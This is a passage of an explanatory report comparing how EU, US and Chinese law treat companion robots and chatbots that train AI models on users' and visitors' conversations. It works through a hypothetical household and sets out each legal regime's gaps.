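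Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* reports that the member states explicitly opposed the article in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. Noerr's lawyers write that the Council, where the member states negotiate, kept only a recital, an explanatory passage that does not create a right by itself. The member states also dropped the Commission's proposal that a body other than the board help decide what counts as "personal data". That question matters to robot makers, many of whom rely on stripping names from transcripts. Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a commentary from June, criticizes both decisions. Until the Council and the European Parliament agree on a final text, the existing conditions apply.

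Article 88c would not have changed much for Paul, because a company would still have had to weigh its interests against his. ZTFR's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* concludes that the article "clarifies, but it does not transform". It also notes that a right to object is largely theoretical once a model has learned from the data.

A second proposal, Article 9(2)(k), would matter more to him. It would let companies train on sensitive data they collected incidentally, if they had tried to avoid collecting it and removed what they found, unless removal took disproportionate effort. A news site could plausibly argue that its readers' comments mention illness only incidentally, but a company that sells lonely people a robot to confide in would struggle to make that argument.

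### What the AI Act and the Data Act add

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned software that infers people's emotions from their faces, voices or other biometric data at work or in schools, but the ban does not cover homes. Inferring from Paul's voice that he feels low would count as emotion recognition under the Act, but inferring the same from a transcript would not, because text is not biometric data.

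Outside work and schools, the act treats emotion recognition as high-risk and requires testing and documentation. Those requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but Addleshaw Goddard reported in March that the Council and Parliament had both moved to extend the deadlines. The act also requires whoever uses such a system to tell the people exposed to it, but exempts private individuals using one at home. Marta therefore doesn't have to warn Paul, and the maker can argue that she, not the company, is the user. Her cleaner might have a better claim under the act's workplace rules, since Marta's home is the cleaner's workplace, though the drafters were probably thinking of employers who monitor staff.

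The act also prohibits manipulative or deceptive techniques that distort people's behaviour, and the exploitation of people who are vulnerable because of age, disability or poverty. But these practices are prohibited only if they cause significant harm or are reasonably likely to. A robot that got Marta to confide in it by promising to keep her words secret would be deceptive, but she would have trouble proving that training a model on those words had harmed her significantly.

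*China's regulation on AI companions takes force* (Duball) reports that since 2 August 2026 companies also have to disclose that a companion or chatbot is not human. Marta would learn nothing new from this disclosure.

The most useful part of the act for this question may be the requirement that providers of general models publish a summary of their training data. Under the Commission's template, the summary covers whether they used data from people's interactions with their models or other products. If Amazon trained a new Nova model on recordings from its Astro robots, the summary should disclose it. Paul would learn that the model was trained on robot recordings, but not whether his were included.

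The Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives people who own or rent a connected product a right to the data that its use generates, including the right to pass it to another company. A household renting a NEO would qualify. The maker may use the non-personal data, such as joint readings, only under a contract with the user. It therefore has to ask before it profits from a robot's movements, although it can put the permission in its standard terms. The act probably does not cover the audio and video a product records, or conclusions that software draws from the raw data. Marta could demand the log of when she touched the robot, but would need the GDPR to get its notes on her moods. The act gives Paul no such rights because he is not a user.

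### The United States, state by state

The United States has no general federal privacy law, only laws for particular sectors and groups, such as HIPAA for medical providers and COPPA for young children. Ohio has no general privacy law either, so if Marta and Paul live there, Paul has little law to rely on.

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, so it could pursue a robot maker that promised not to train on conversations and then did. In February 2024 its staff warned that a company may break the law by quietly rewriting its terms to allow AI training on data it already holds. The agency has made companies delete models built from wrongly obtained data. But a maker that wrote "improve our services" in its policy from the beginning has made no promise against training that the FTC could enforce.

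In September 2025 the FTC opened an inquiry into AI companions. Associated Press coverage in The Answer Detroit's *California governor signs law to protect kids* describes its focus as potential risks to children. The commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character.AI, to explain, among other things, how they use and share personal information from conversations. None of the seven sells a companion robot. Such an inquiry collects information and creates no new rules, but its findings could help the public learn what companies do with these conversations.

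Some states protect Paul much better than others. Federal wiretapping law allows a recording if one party to the conversation consents, which Marta arguably did when she accepted the terms. California and about ten other states generally require everyone's consent. Apple paid $95 million to settle claims that its assistant Siri had recorded private conversations after switching on by accident, while denying wrongdoing. These laws concern recording, so if Paul had agreed to be recorded, they would give him little say over the training.

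In Illinois, a company needs written permission before it takes a voiceprint or a scan of someone's face, and the law protects visitors as well as customers. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless one. If a maker had 10,000 robots in Illinois and each took one visitor's voiceprint without permission, it would face claims of at least $10 million. An automatic "guest mode" could therefore get a robot's maker sued. A voiceprint is a measurement that identifies a speaker, so an ordinary recording of a visitor doesn't count as one, nor does its transcript, and the maker could train on the transcript without breaking this law.

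Since January 2026, by contrast, Texas's biometric law has exempted companies that use voiceprints or face scans to train AI, unless the system's purpose is to identify particular people.

Paul is probably best off in Washington State. Its health-data law covers both what people say about their health and what software infers about it, so it would cover the antidepressants and a guess that he was depressed. The law protects anyone whose health data a company collects in the state. Companies need consent to collect more data than the requested service requires, and people can sue. New York nearly had a health-data law too, but Governor Hochul rejected it in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025).

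Around 20 states have broader privacy laws. Under California's law, Paul could ask a large enough company to delete his data, stop selling it and limit its use of sensitive details. The company doesn't need his permission beforehand, and using the data to train its own model does not count as a sale.

A few states have started to require disclosures about AI training data. Since July 2026, companies covered by Connecticut's privacy law have had to state in their privacy notices whether they use personal data to train large language models. Three of the four robot policies compared earlier contain no such statement. California requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, and New York legislators have advanced a version of that requirement that would require more detail about personal information, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation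 Targeting Chatbots and Pricing*.

### Chatbot laws reach robots but hardly touch training

According to LaCasse's *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*, twelve states had passed some kind of chatbot safety law by July 2026. Legislators had apps in mind, but the laws' definitions mostly fit robots too.

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, defines companion chatbots in much the same way as the state's toy ban. According to LegiScan's *CA SB243*, it exempts a stand-alone voice device only if the device "does not sustain a relationship across multiple interactions" and is unlikely to stir the user's emotions. A kitchen speaker that sets timers probably qualifies, but ElliQ and Moxie do not, because their makers sell them for the relationship they form with users.

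SB 243 requires companies to tell people that they are talking to AI when they might otherwise be misled, to have a plan for users who mention suicide, and to take extra care with children. Injured people can sue for at least $1,000 per violation, and the damages could be massive, according to Crowell & Moring's *California's Chatbot Bill May Impose Substantial Compliance Burdens on Many Companies*. The law doesn't restrict training. James Steyer of Common Sense Media, who wanted a stronger law for children, told the Associated Press it was "basically a Nothing Burger." In September 2026 California added laws that limit children's chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*) and require developers to assess risks to children and submit to audits.

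New York State Senate's *Section 1700* (2025) sets out the definitions in the older of New York's two chatbot laws. They mention software that detects emotion from text, voices, faces or the way people walk. But a system counts as an AI companion only if it remembers past sessions, asks unprompted questions about feelings and keeps up a dialogue about personal matters. California's definition is slightly broader because it does not depend on memory or unprompted questions, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation*. New York defines a "user" as someone who uses the companion, so Paul is not one unless he talks to the robot himself.

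The newer law, New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), covers any generative AI that holds a continuing conversation in writing or sound. It has no exception for devices, so it covers talking robots. It forbids twelve kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18, including flattery, emotional appeals and claims to be human. Adults can have these features only after the company has checked their age by an approved method. Governor Hochul signed the law on 28 October 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

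One of the twelve prohibits the companion from using, during a conversation, information about a child's health or personal matters that it learned more than 12 hours earlier or in a previous session. At the signing, Hochul said that chatbots would no longer "be allowed to keep sensitive information" about a minor's health, LaCasse reports. But the text restricts what the companion uses while it is talking to the child, and does not stop the company from keeping the transcript.

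The law seems to restrict the smaller privacy risk more than the larger one. A robot in New York that remembered a conversation with a child and asked the next week whether Ben had moved away would break the law, even if it kept its memory entirely on the device, while a company that stored the same conversation for 18 months and trained a model on it might not. The remedies are stronger than the rule, since a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and "any algorithm trained in such data", and can impose penalties of up to $25,000 per violation. The state's attorney general could argue that a model trained on a child's old conversations "uses" them whenever it talks to that child. That would be a stretch, but the wording is loose enough to allow the attempt. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told LaCasse that the prohibitions are broad and somewhat undefined.

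The state laws are also politically vulnerable. President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI, and Congress has done little to regulate it, according to *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026).

### China's rule on training with conversations

China's measures on human-like AI services deal directly with training on conversations with AI companions. Five government departments issued the measures in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), they cover services offered to the public in China that imitate a person's personality, thinking and way of communicating to provide continuing emotional interaction. They do not cover customer-service bots. The measures do not mention robots, but Duan and colleagues give children's companion toys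 as a typical example of emotional AI with a body. ElliQ would fit the definition, but Tau's cleaning robot would not.

The first draft, which the government published in December 2025, barred companies from training models on users' interaction data or sensitive personal information without the user's separate consent, meaning consent to that use alone (reproduced in CTILS, *China's Initiative to Regulate Anthropomorphic AI*). Carnegie Endowment (2026) judged this the most burdensome of the draft's operational requirements. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* predicted that the requirement would make the data "almost impossible to obtain" and hurt the companies' products.

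The final text is narrower. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation of the measures, Article 16 requires separate consent only for interaction data that is also sensitive personal information. Latham & Watkins reads it the same way. Under China's general privacy law, sensitive information includes health, biometrics, religion, finances and movements, along with all personal information about children under 14. Separate consent is therefore needed for a child's whole conversation with a toy, but only for the parts of an adult's conversation that reveal sensitive information. Marta's remarks about her knees would need separate consent, but her views on a television series would not.

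Even so, Duan and colleagues expect that companies will have to change their practices, because the industry has generally trained on conversations unless users opted out. They see the rule as a way to stop companies from using an emotional relationship to hide wider use of data.

Article 16 protects "users", so Paul has to rely on the general privacy law. On paper, that law protects him unusually well because it has no equivalent of Europe's "legitimate interests" basis for using data. Without a contract or public duty to justify the use, the maker would need Paul's consent to use his words and separate consent to use the information about his antidepressants. But Duan and colleagues find that the law lacks workable guidance for devices that are always present and always sensing.

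The measures also require companies to let users copy and delete their chat histories, and bar them from passing the data to others without clear consent. Companies may not prolong a conversation to stop someone from leaving, which would rule out the "one more thing" reply described earlier. They must file a safety assessment that covers how they handle training data, both before launch and when they reach a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. Provincial regulators review these reports every year and can inspect a company that has not done the assessment properly. Officials therefore get information about training that parents and toy testers in the United States do not have.

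The measures' own penalties are small. Where no other law sets a fine, a company that refuses to correct a violation risks 10,000 to 100,000 yuan, or about $1,500 to $15,000, and up to twice that if it endangers someone's life or health. The general privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, so the possible fine depends on which law officials choose to use. The measures also require companies to collect more data about their users, including their age and an emergency contact.

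Since 2023, South Korea has required businesses that film people in public places with moving cameras, including those on robots, to make the filming obvious, for example with a light, a sound or a sign. The rule does not apply inside private homes. If someone visits the owner of a Hyodol, a doll that South Korean welfare services give out, only general privacy law protects the visitor.

### When the company or the data moves

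If the maker goes out of business before it trains anything and another company buys the transcripts, European law binds the buyer to the same limits on how the data may be used as the seller. In China, the seller has to tell people who is taking over their data, and the buyer needs fresh consent to use it for something new. In the United States, a privacy ombudsman can be appointed to advise the bankruptcy court, but mainly when the failed company had promised not to transfer its customers' data. The four robot makers compared earlier made no such promise.

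Enforcement is harder across borders. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that sell to people in the EU, but a French regulator has little power to enforce it against a small maker with no office or assets in Europe. Latham & Watkins thinks China's new measures probably do not apply to providers abroad. The United States mostly does not restrict exports of personal data, but since April 2025 a Justice Department rule has restricted bulk transfers of Americans' sensitive data to China and five other countries.

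A model is also easier to move across borders than the recordings it was trained on. If the European board is right that a model which can reproduce Paul's words contains his personal data, sending that model abroad exports his data. A company would have to test the model for memorised conversations to know whether it was exporting personal data.

| Gap | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
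| Visitors | Same rights as the owner, if they find out | Strong in Illinois and Washington, weak in Ohio | General privacy law requires consent; the companion rules protect only users |
| Inferred emotion | Banned at work and in schools, not at home; a mood gets extra protection only if it reveals something like illness | Washington covers inferred health; most states have no rule on moods | Extra protection only if it reveals something like illness |
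| A maker's own training | Possible without consent for ordinary data; explicit consent for sensitive data | Mostly allowed unless the maker breaks a promise | Separate consent for users' sensitive conversations |
| Company sale | Buyer must keep to compatible purposes | Depends largely on the seller's privacy policy | Notice to people, and new consent for a new purpose |
| Cross-border transfer | Safeguards required, but hard to enforce against small foreign makers | Few limits, apart from bulk sensitive data going to six countries | Controls on exports; the companion rules probably do not reach foreign providers |
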